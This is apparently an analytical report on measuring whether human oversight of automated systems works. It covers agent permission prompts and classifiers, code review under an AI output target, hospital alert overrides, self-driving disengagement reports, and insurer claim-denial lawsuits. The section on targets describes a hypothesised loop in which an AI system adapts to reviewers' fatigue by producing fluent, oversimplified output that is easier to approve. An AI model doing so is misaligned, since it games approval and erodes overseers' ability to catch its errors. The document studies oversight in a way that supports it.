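Changes to the product can shift the figures even more. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that Claude now works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the old default. The increase came from Anthropic replacing most of the prompts with a classifier, not from users becoming nine times as trusting. Anyone comparing logs from before and after the change would need to treat them as logs from two different systems.

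Vorwerck also describes an analysis at the software company Gusto, which found that the classifier had blocked at least one action in about 10% of sessions since mid-May. She takes this as evidence that the classifier is useful without being disruptive. But a count of blocked actions has the same weakness as a human override rate, since it includes needless blocks and omits dangerous actions the classifier missed.

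To look for harm in real sessions, Anthropic had a model review sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026 and grade how serious any harm was. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a severe harmful action the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

These are shares of flagged sessions, and the ranking could reverse across all sessions. If the safety systems flagged 1 in 1,000 manual sessions and 3 in 1,000 auto mode sessions, a million sessions of each kind would contain 63 severe cases with manual approval and 72 with auto mode. Users also chose their own mode, and they may have chosen manual approval for riskier work.

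### Watching the agent or losing touch with it

In February, Anthropic interpreted the rise in both auto-approvals and interruptions as a change in how users oversee Claude. New users check each action in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let Claude work, watch what it does and step in when something goes wrong. On this view, people can oversee an agent well without approving every action, if they can intervene when it matters.

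Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the design of current agents wears down the people who oversee them. They start from Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation about industrial automation that the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets. The operator is therefore least prepared for the rare cases that require taking over.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that agents make this worse because they produce plans, reasoning and actions faster than a person can read them. The person also wants to finish her own task, so she has a reason to approve quickly. As she keeps doing this, she gets less practice at judging the work and loses some of the skill and awareness she needs to notice an error, an effect they summarize as "oversight degrades the overseer".

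Their position paper draws its evidence largely from other kinds of automation, studies of chatbot users, and developers' accounts of their own work. It doesn't follow the same people as they supervise agents over months. The rise in interruptions also counts against the simplest form of the argument, in which experienced users stop intervening.

Anthropic estimated that a human was involved in some way in 87% of the simplest actions that agents took through its API, but in only 67% of actions in highly complex tasks. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical when there are many steps, and that complex tasks may come from experienced users. Mitchell and colleagues would also expect people to be least involved in the work that is hardest to follow.

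In its August announcement, Anthropic also came close to Mitchell and colleagues' diagnosis of permission prompts, describing the prompts as a burden that users had stopped taking seriously. They disagree mainly about the remedy. Anthropic gave the checking to a classifier, while Mitchell and colleagues want agents and workplaces to help people keep paying attention, for example through breaks, rotation and regular practice without AI.

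Both accounts could be partly true. A user may learn over several months what is worth watching and still become less attentive during each long session.

Counting more approvals and interruptions won't show how well users catch errors. Suppose Claude goes seriously wrong in 100 of an experienced user's 1,000 turns, and she interrupts 90 times. About 9 of those interruptions will fall on turns that went wrong if they are unrelated to the errors, but nearly all 90 could if she is watching closely. The interruption rate is 9% in both cases.

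Mitchell and colleagues propose several kinds of monitoring that could help. Together with a test of unaided skill, they would give different results under the two accounts:

| Evidence | If users have learned to watch | If use wears them down |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, given to the same people over several months | Detection rate holds or rises | Detection rate falls |
| Independent audit of turns with and without interruptions | Interruptions cluster where Claude went wrong | Many serious errors pass without one |
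| Requests for more information as the stakes rise | Increase | Stay flat or decrease |
| The same task without AI | Skill holds | Skill declines |

Planting errors would be the most direct test, provided they also appear in auto-approved sessions, where users have to notice problems without being asked to review anything. Following the same people over time matters because comparing newcomers with veterans would repeat the selection problem in Anthropic's data.

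Review time and override rates are easier to collect but less conclusive. Mitchell and colleagues suggest looking for reviews that get shorter while approvals stay constant, and for a falling rate of disagreement. But an improving AI would also produce both patterns.

### A company that doubled its pull requests

Software companies keep unusually detailed logs. A developer proposes a change to the code as a "pull request", colleagues can comment on it, and someone then merges it into the product or closes it. If a merged change causes trouble, a developer can undo ("revert") it with another pull request.

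*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied logs from a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Most estimates use the 564 developers who were active for at least three months.

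The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. AI probably didn't cause all of the increase. He et al. compared developers with their colleagues in the same month and estimated that AI had increased output by a factor of 1.46 at April 2026 usage levels. Estimates of the average effect of adopting AI ranged from 14% to 42%, depending on the method.

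Human review didn't keep pace. The total number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1, while the number of reviewers grew by a factor of 1.5. Starting from 100 pull requests in early 2025, the published shares imply roughly the following:

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
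| No human review | 11 | 99 |

People wrote comments on more pull requests than before, so reviewers' total work did not fall. But the share of pull requests with a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%, and the number that no person reviewed rose ninefold. The median pull request also grew from 35 to 61 lines, so a typical review had more code to cover. Automated reviewers made up for some of the missing human review, and the share of pull requests they checked rose from about 19% to 84%.

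Judging from the logs, human comments per 100 pull requests probably fell because each reviewer had twice as many pull requests. A manager tracking this rate could take the fall as a sign of cleaner code.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no sign of AI use, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with such signs. By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level for pull requests with signs of AI use and to 46% for the others. Because comments fell in both groups, AI authorship alone doesn't explain the decline, although some pull requests in the second group may have contained AI-written code that left no trace.

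*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that people closed most pull requests written jointly by a human and an AI without explicit review. Joint pull requests from contributors who didn't own the code got less scrutiny than those from core members, the opposite of the pattern for human-only work. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI-written pull requests were no less likely to get a human review than others by the same author in the same month, and took about 20% longer to be merged after that review. How closely people check AI-written code seems to depend on the workplace as well as the tool.

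### What a flat revert rate proves

He and colleagues describe the company's merge rate as essentially flat, but it fell from 91% to 85%, so the share of pull requests that weren't merged rose from 9% to 15%. Because volume also grew, the number of unmerged pull requests per developer rose from 1.9 to about 6.6 a month, though some of the later ones may still have been open when the data ended. A high merge rate is also weak evidence of quality when the people who decide what to merge are reviewing less of it.

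Reverts, which undo earlier changes, are more informative because they happen after the merge. Their share of pull requests fell slightly, whereas one would expect it to rise if weaker review had let many more serious faults through. In the fitted results, each developer's reverts grew by a factor of 1.4, while all pull requests grew by a factor of 1.8.

But a revert requires three things: the change has a fault, someone notices it, and that person chooses to undo the change instead of repairing it. The revert rate is therefore

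$$\text{share with a serious fault} \times \text{chance of noticing} \times \text{chance of undoing}.$$

If 4% of changes are faulty, people notice half of the faults, and they undo half of those changes, the revert rate is 1%. If faults double to 8% and people notice only a quarter of them, the revert rate is still 1%. Faults could well become harder to notice when fewer people have read the code. AI may also make repairs so easy that developers more often fix faulty code instead of undoing the change.

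The company's bug fixes point to that possibility, since the number of bug-fixing pull requests per developer grew by a factor of 2.6, faster than pull requests overall. No records linked these fixes to the original faults, so developers may have been clearing a backlog of old bugs or repairing new ones that AI had introduced. A rough check found no sign of new faults. In the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the code than a new feature.

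In the study, pull requests labelled as AI-written were 6.7 percentage points less likely than others to be reverts in the months after the target was set. This means that pull requests that undo earlier work seldom carried the AI label, not that people undid AI-written code less often.

A flat revert rate is therefore decent evidence that there was no surge of obvious faults that developers notice soon and prefer to undo. He and colleagues draw much the same conclusion and say they can't rule out other costs to quality, such as incidents or code that becomes harder to maintain. To learn more, the company would need a blind random audit of merged changes.

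### Overridden warnings in hospitals

Hospitals had the problem of ignored prompts well before AI agents existed. Their prescribing software warns doctors about dangers such as a harmful interaction between two drugs, and doctors can override a warning by prescribing the drug anyway. Because an override here means dismissing a warning, a high override rate can be a sign of inattention, whereas when people review AI decisions, a low override rate can be a sign of it.

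Mitchell and colleagues draw their proposal for tracking override rates from research on these warnings, citing a 2017 study by Ancker, Edwards and colleagues on how workload, work complexity and repeated alerts affect alert fatigue. A rising override rate could be a symptom of fatigue, but it could also mean that the software has started giving more pointless warnings.

Experts can separate these explanations by comparing each override with the patient's record and judging whether the doctor was right to dismiss the warning. This supplies what the log lacks, but looking only at the overrides can still mislead. Suppose the software gives 1,000 warnings, of which 100 are justified, and doctors override 900:

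| | Doctors who judge each warning | Doctors who dismiss nine in ten regardless |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings overridden | 900 | 900 |
| Justified warnings overridden | 0 | 90 |
| Share of overrides that experts would call right | 100% | 90% |
| Share of justified warnings that doctors followed | 100% | 10% |

The careless doctors overrode 90 of the 100 warnings about real dangers, yet experts would approve of 90% of their overrides because most of the warnings were pointless. The hospital also needs experts to judge a sample of the warnings that doctors followed, so that it can estimate how many warnings were justified and what share of those the doctors followed.

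The same applies to permission prompts. Even if experts found that 99% of the approved commands in a log were harmless, users might have approved nearly every dangerous command they were shown.

### Disengagement reports for self-driving cars

For years, California kept a public count of human overrides in self-driving cars. Companies testing the cars had to report "disengagements", in which the car's autonomous mode was switched off. *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, a section of the California Code of Regulations, covered disengagements with a test driver on board when the technology had detected a failure or when safe operation required the driver to take over immediately.

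In practice, the count was broader, because companies had to report any deactivation, including precautionary and routine ones, according to the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) in the *Final Statement of Reasons* for its new rules. The DMV dropped the requirement because it "did not provide meaningful safety insights". It wanted data on the cars' performance, but the disengagement counts also reflected companies' operational decisions and caution.

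Companies' disengagement figures weren't comparable, mainly because their drivers followed different rules about when to take over. Suppose two companies each drive 10,000 miles with identical software, and each encounters 10 dangerous situations. One tells its drivers to take over whenever they have doubts. They take over 50 times and deal with all 10 dangers. The other tells its drivers to wait until they are sure. They take over 12 times, deal with 8 of the dangers and have two collisions. The second company reports about a quarter as many disengagements, although its testing was less safe.

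Differences in routes could distort the comparison too, since drivers have fewer reasons to intervene on a quiet suburban road than in a crowded city centre. The legal definition could also distort it, because whether safety "required" a takeover is a matter of judgement, and a cautious company might report cases that another would leave out.

Any company that wanted a low figure therefore had an incentive to choose easy roads, interpret the definition narrowly or discourage drivers from taking over. Discouraging takeovers would be the most harmful, because it would weaken the safeguard the figure was supposed to describe. The DMV doesn't accuse companies of doing this. It said it was concerned, as were those who commented on the draft, that companies were reporting too many routine events.

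California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced the approval of the new rules on 28 April 2026. A test driver's takeover now counts only if it responds to a system failure, which the DMV defines as a malfunction or degradation that prevents the system from reliably doing its part of the driving. Companies must also report other data, including collisions, hard braking, vehicles that get stuck and miles travelled (Transport Topics, *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*). These duties vary with the type of permit and whether the vehicle needs a driver (Inside Global Tech).

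Collisions and hard braking are useful additions because they can reveal dangers that a driver failed to prevent. Miles travelled make it possible to calculate rates. The new count of takeovers still involves judgement. If the software misreads a junction while every component works normally, a company has to decide whether the driver intervened because of a system failure or merely as a precaution.

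Some of those who asked for the change were companies that would benefit from dropping an unflattering statistic, though their criticisms of it may still be valid. But excluding precautionary takeovers loses some information, since a driver's doubts may be an early sign of a weakness that hasn't yet caused a collision. A company could keep recording every takeover for its own engineers and have experts judge a sample, without publishing the total as a safety score.

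### When a measure becomes a target

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The software company with the doubling target is a useful case because He and colleagues looked for signs that developers had inflated the count.

There were few signs that developers had inflated the count of pull requests to meet the target. Output barely changed when the chief technology officer announced the target, and it rose only as developers began using AI and gained experience with it. Pull requests became larger, but they would have become smaller if developers had split up their work to raise the count. Features and bug fixes grew faster than routine maintenance, and extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. The rise in output seems to reflect a real increase in activity, although none of this shows that the additional code was valuable.

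The distortion appeared elsewhere. The target counted merged pull requests and ignored how carefully anyone had read them, so the company could reach it while human review became thinner. A target can do this even if nobody cheats, because people have limited time and the target tells them where to spend it. (The company's growing use of AI would have strained its reviewers without a target as well, and a study of one company can't separate the two effects.)

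He and colleagues recommend setting targets for the coverage and depth of review alongside those for output. Reviewers could game these targets too. The study counts a review as substantive if it includes a comment written by a person, so someone under pressure could meet a depth target by typing "looks good". A reviewer could meet a minimum review time just as easily by leaving the file open without reading it.

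The same pressure can distort correction burden and routing figures. Reviewers have a reason to let errors pass if an insurer rewards them for making fewer corrections, and to make needless changes if it rewards them for making more. If the insurer rewards high coverage, managers can raise the figure by lowering the confidence threshold. Mitchell and colleagues warn that their proposed monitoring is vulnerable to Goodhart's law, and that employers could rate reviewers' performance using data collected to support them.

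Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop in which an AI system adapts to its reviewers' fatigue. Developers often train and evaluate AI systems using people's approval. If tired reviewers approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim, training could favour confident summaries and oversimplified plans, which would make careful review harder and lead to more hasty approvals. Mitchell and colleagues report no measurements of this loop in a working system. To guard against it, they suggest comparing an agent's style with signs of fatigue in its users, and using approvals for training only after auditing them against an independent measure of how well people oversee the system.

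## Investigations and official rules on human review

A log entry showing that a doctor approved a decision doesn't establish that the doctor examined the case. Critics of two American health insurers, Cigna and UnitedHealth, say doctors signed off on decisions that software had effectively made. Both companies deny this.

### Cigna's batch denials

In 2023, The Capitol Forum and ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, reported on a system that Cigna calls PXDX, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". It uses a list of tests and treatments that Cigna accepts for particular illnesses. If a claim doesn't match the list, the software marks it for denial and passes it to one of the company's doctors. Former Cigna doctors said they signed these denials in batches without opening the patients' files. One said it took about ten seconds to sign 50.

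Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each case, according to internal documents. That is about 100 hours of work in total. One doctor rejected 121,000 claims in the first two months of that year, which would have taken about 40 hours at the average speed.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said the system speeds up payment for routine screenings. It also said it was "incorrect" that doctors could reject claims without examining them, but declined to give details. Cigna pointed out that these reviews happen after treatment, so they determine who pays and not whether the patient gets care.

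An average of 1.2 seconds is strong evidence that doctors were not reading the medical files, because nobody can read one that fast. It is much weaker evidence of how many denials were wrong. If the list was sound, most denials could have been right even though no doctor had looked at the files. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team created the system, defended it in roughly this way, saying it cheaply identified claims that Cigna had a right to refuse.

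Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it for medical reasons. California's regulations call for a "thorough, fair and objective investigation", and Maryland's insurance regulator told ProPublica that doctors who rubber-stamped the software's output would have trouble complying with state law. Under rules like these, every medical denial is an exception, whether or not the software was right. Cigna's routing recall for these mandatory reviews would be 100% if it counted signatures, but close to zero if it counted opened files and the former doctors are right.

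Cost explains much of the design. Processing a denial normally could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had been paying many small claims without examining them. Having doctors sign denials in batches made it cheap to refuse claims. Cigna estimated that adding one nerve test to the list would produce over 17,800 more denials a year and save about $2.4 million. The company also sent its doctors monthly scorecards showing how quickly they had cleared PXDX cases.

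Patients sued Cigna in a California federal court in July 2023. In March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd let part of the case proceed but dismissed six plaintiffs' claims for denied benefits, with permission to amend, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025). He also accepted Cigna's argument that three plaintiffs had no standing to claim that PXDX had denied their treatment, as InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* reports. Patients can have trouble telling which system handled their claim, because a doctor's signature appears on the denial letter either way.

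By August 2026, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation* (2026). On 30 October 2026, the California plaintiffs asked the court to let them represent a class of 3 million people (Hoff, *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*, 2026). An earlier order set the trial for 30 November 2027, so the central allegation, that doctors denied claims without reviewing them, has not yet been tested at trial. A second class action over PXDX is under way in Connecticut.

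### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

nH Predict is software from naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary. It compares a patient with similar patients and estimates how much care she will need after leaving hospital, such as rehabilitation in a nursing facility. In November 2023, the estates of two patients sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota. Their *Class Action Complaint* (2023) alleges that the company used the software to override patients' own doctors, knew it had a "90% error rate", and carried on because only about 0.2% of patients would appeal.

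The 90% figure is the share of denials that the plaintiffs allege were reversed on appeal, according to Judge John Tunheim's summary of their case in *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025). They also allege that employees had to follow the software's estimates or risk losing their jobs. UnitedHealth replied, in a statement quoted in InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, that "Coverage decisions are only made by medical directors – not by AI".

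No court has decided which side is right. Tunheim dismissed several claims because federal law displaced them, but let the breach of contract claims continue. The remaining dispute is whether "clinical services staff" and "physicians" made the decisions, as UnitedHealth's plan documents had said they would. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) expressly leaves for later whether the company used nH Predict to make coverage decisions.

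Signatures alone can't show whether medical directors used their own judgement, because a director could sign every decision and still follow the software every time. More useful evidence would be how often directors departed from the software's estimate, what happened to employees who did, and how decisions changed after UnitedHealth began using the software in July 2019. The March 2026 order requires the company to produce much of this evidence, including policies from 2017 onwards, performance evaluations, and documents on whether the designers meant the software to replace doctors' judgement.

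The same order cites a 2024 Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. That fits the plaintiffs' account, but doctors applying a stricter policy could have produced the same increase.

The court refused the plaintiffs' requests for the software's source code and for documents on whether it met accepted standards of medical practice. A verdict could therefore establish who made the decisions without establishing how many were wrong. UnitedHealth filed its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) in September. Under Elkins's (2026) *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, the plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to approve a class, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027.

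### What appeal reversals reveal

If patients appeal 0.2% of denials and win 90% of those appeals, then out of 10,000 denials, 20 are appealed and 18 are overturned. The appeals don't show how many of the other 9,980 denials were wrong. Calling 90% the software's error rate assumes that the appealed denials were typical of all denials.

They probably weren't, because people with strong cases have more reason to appeal. Let $w$ be the share of denials that are wrong, $g$ the share of wrong denials that patients appeal, and $h$ the share of right denials that they appeal. If every appeal reaches the right result, the reversal rate is

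$$\frac{w\,g}{w\,g + (1-w)\,h}.$$

This equals $w$ only if $g$ and $h$ are the same. Suppose an insurer denies 1,000 claims, 100 of them wrongly. If half of the wrongly denied patients appeal and 1% of the others do, the insurer will receive 59 appeals and reverse 50 denials. The reversal rate is 85%, although only 10% of the denials were wrong.

Reversals set a minimum for how many denials were wrong, and official figures give a much more informative minimum than the lawsuit's numbers do. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), from the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG), examined requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities in June 2024. It covered 19 organisations that run private Medicare plans, known as Medicare Advantage. Patients or their doctors appealed 18% of the denials,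 and the plans reversed 95% of the appealed denials.

The next table compares these figures with the lawsuit's and with totals for all Medicare Advantage denials in 2023. The totals come from *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers. The last two columns assume that appeals always reach the right result.

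| Denials | Appealed | Reversed on appeal | Lowest possible share wrong | Highest possible share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nursing facility admissions, June 2024 | 18% | 95% | 17% | 99% |
| All Medicare Advantage requests, 2023 | about 12% | over 80% | about 10% | about 98% |
| nH Predict, as alleged | 0.2% | 90% | 0.2% | 99.98% |

An error rate of at least 17% is serious for denials of nursing care, and HHS OIG also expressed concern about patients who hadn't appealed. But these figures aren't about nH Predict, because they cover requests for admission, whereas the software estimates how much care a patient needs. naviHealth processed half of the requests. The plans reversed 97% of its appealed denials, compared with 95% of all appealed denials, so its first decisions don't look much worse than other reviewers'.

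The lawsuit's 0.2% appeal rate may not apply to nH Predict's patients either. Ali Rogin reported the same figure for PBS News Hour, from federal data on 49 million insurance denials in 2021. If the plaintiffs took it from there, it covers denials by insurers in general. The appeal rate for nursing facility admissions was about 90 times as high.

Reviewing a random sample of denials avoids the bias of counting only those that people appealed. In 2018, the inspector general reported that Medicare Advantage plans had reversed about 75% of appealed denials, according to JD Supra. In its later study, experts reviewed a random sample of denials from one week in June 2019 and found that 13% of the denied requests for advance approval met Medicare's coverage rules (HHS OIG). The two figures come from different years, and the 75% also includes refusals to pay for care already given, so differences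 between appealed and other denials may not fully explain the gap. Still, the 13% is far closer to what people usually mean by an error rate. If the same rate held for the 3.2 million requests that plans denied in 2023, over 400,000 of those denials were wrong.

A reversal doesn't always show that the first reviewer made a mistake. The decision may have been right on the evidence available at the time, with the patient's doctor supplying a missing document later. An appeal can also uphold a wrong decision. Nick van Terheyden, a physician insured through Cigna, appealed its refusal to pay for a $350 vitamin D test that had found a deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden had no earlier record of a deficiency. An outside reviewer overturned it seven months after the test.

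Reversal rates depend partly on who hears the appeal and how strict they are. According to the American Hospital Association (AHA), plans reversed 36% of appealed denials for long-term care hospitals and 43% for inpatient rehabilitation, where some rates ranged from 14% to 86%. A 14% rate could mean that the first reviewers were careful or that the people hearing appeals rarely overturned denials.

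### What official rules ask for

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. The article sets no minimum detection rate, override rate or review time. Its only numerical requirement for human review is that two people must normally confirm a match from remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places, before anyone acts on it. Technical standards written to support the Act could add more precise measures.

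Amendments that took effect in July 2026 gave organisations longer to prepare for the law's duties on high-risk systems. The start date moved to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Gaube and colleagues make "effective" more specific by distinguishing three levels of oversight, each harder to achieve than the last. At the first level, people take over when the AI fails or reaches its limits, which depends on routing recall and timing. At the second, they detect wrong outputs, which evaluators can measure by planting errors. At the third, people and AI together do better than either alone, which can only be shown by comparing outcomes, as in the Taobao and mammography trials.

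They also separate the person who checks individual outputs from those who monitor the system as a whole or enforce its legal obligations. This distinction matters in Cigna's case because a doctor who opened every file could help individual patients, but if the list was wrong, someone would still have to notice the pattern and change the list.

In September 2025, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's institutions, published *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*, a paper on common mistakes about oversight. One mistake it describes is expecting a system to pass unusual cases to a person. A system may detect that it is uncertain and still carry on, unless its designers have given it a way to hand the case over. The AI systems in the hospital benchmark had a way to do this, but their confidence was still a poor guide to which cases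 they should hand over.

A decision can still be automated even if a person makes the final choice. The EDPS recommends that organisations treat a system as if it were deciding alone when operators rely heavily on its suggestions. It cites HART, a tool that Durham police in England introduced in 2017 to predict reoffending, and says officers frequently followed its recommendations. It would be more informative to know how often they followed HART when it was wrong.

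The EDPS also warns against assuming that reviewers have the power to object. When England's exam regulator used an algorithm to set grades in 2020, about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The regulator's external advisory group had no authority to change the algorithm, so even members who saw its faults couldn't have corrected them.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do the oversight the policies assign to them. He argues that such policies can also do harm, because the promise of human review makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty algorithms. He proposes requiring agencies to show, before they use an algorithm, that it is appropriate and that evidence supports the planned form of oversight. An agency would then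 have to test whether reviewers catch errors before relying on their approval.

Singapore's financial regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, asks banks to match their controls to the risks of each use of AI. It also has a framework for AI agents in finance, which covers how banks authorise and record an agent's actions and escalate them to people. Wei You Pan, an executive at the database company MongoDB, describes both in The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*. He cites a McKinsey estimate that human oversight made up 70 to 75% of the variable running costs of one bank's customer-service agent. His proposal is that a bank should be able to name the risk each checkpoint controls and should gather evidence on whether people there catch material problems. (MongoDB sells technology to businesses, so it may benefit if banks automate more.)

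### Alarms for fast reviews and rare overrides

An organisation can set its own thresholds without waiting for a regulator. Mitchell and colleagues suggested watching for shrinking review times and falling rates of disagreement, and software could raise an alarm when either drops below a set level.

A minimum review time would have flagged Cigna's denials immediately. The minimum works best when it is based on how long the file takes to read. At 250 words a minute, a 1,200-word file takes nearly five minutes, so a reviewer who decides in 20 seconds has skipped most of it, which may be fine if the claim is an obvious duplicate. The check should count the reviews below the minimum instead of using the average review time. A doctor who signs 90 cases in one second each and spends ten minutes on each of another ten averages about a minute per case, even though she read only a tenth of them.

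Time alarms miss reviewers who look at a case but can't see what is wrong with it. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people using the ordinary approval screen took a median of 16 seconds and approved 55% of the unsafe requests. A ten-second minimum would probably have passed most of those decisions. A 30-second minimum might have made people wait longer, but the screen would still have lacked the evidence they needed.

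An alarm based on the override rate has to account for how often the AI errs. In the example of 1,000 insurance claims, 35% of the AI's outputs in the review queue were wrong and reviewers overrode 28%. Suppose an alarm goes off when the override rate falls below 5%. If reviewers make no needless changes, their detection rate could fall from 80% to 20% without setting off the alarm, because they would still override 7% of the outputs. If the AI improved until only 1% of the outputs in the queue were wrong, perfect reviewers would override 1% and set off the alarm constantly.

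Whether a run without overrides is suspicious also depends on the number of cases. A reviewer who normally overrides 28% of cases has only a 4% chance of going ten cases without an override, so a run like that is worth checking. If only 1% of outputs are wrong and she catches 80% of them, it takes 373 cases for the chance of no overrides to fall to about 5%. An insurer that applied this 5% test to 100 careful reviewers every month would still flag about five of them each month by chance.

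The two alarms cover different failures:

| What is happening | Short-review alarm | Low-override alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer signs everything unread | Goes off | Goes off |
| Reviewer reads each case but always defers to the AI | Silent | Goes off |
| Reviewer reads nothing but changes one output in ten | Goes off | Silent |
| Reviewer is careful and the AI is nearly always right | Silent | False alarm |
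| Reviewer spends time and makes changes, but misses the serious errors | Silent | Silent |
| Wrong outputs never reach a reviewer | Silent | Silent |

Using both alarms catches the crudest rubber-stamping, which legal checks and a company's managers can't be relied on to detect from signatures alone. A blind audit of some of the flagged reviewer's cases can then show whether she defers too much or has little to correct. Pan also notes that a checkpoint may be worth keeping for accountability even when people rarely intervene, so a low override rate isn't by itself a reason to remove it.

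The alarm also needs to reach someone who can act on the cause. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, internal documents show that naviHealth set a 2023 target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the days nH Predict projected, and staff who missed it risked discipline. If that account is right, a low override rate there would reflect the company's instructions as much as reviewers' inattention. An alarm about that rate would show the managers who set the target that their staff were meeting it.
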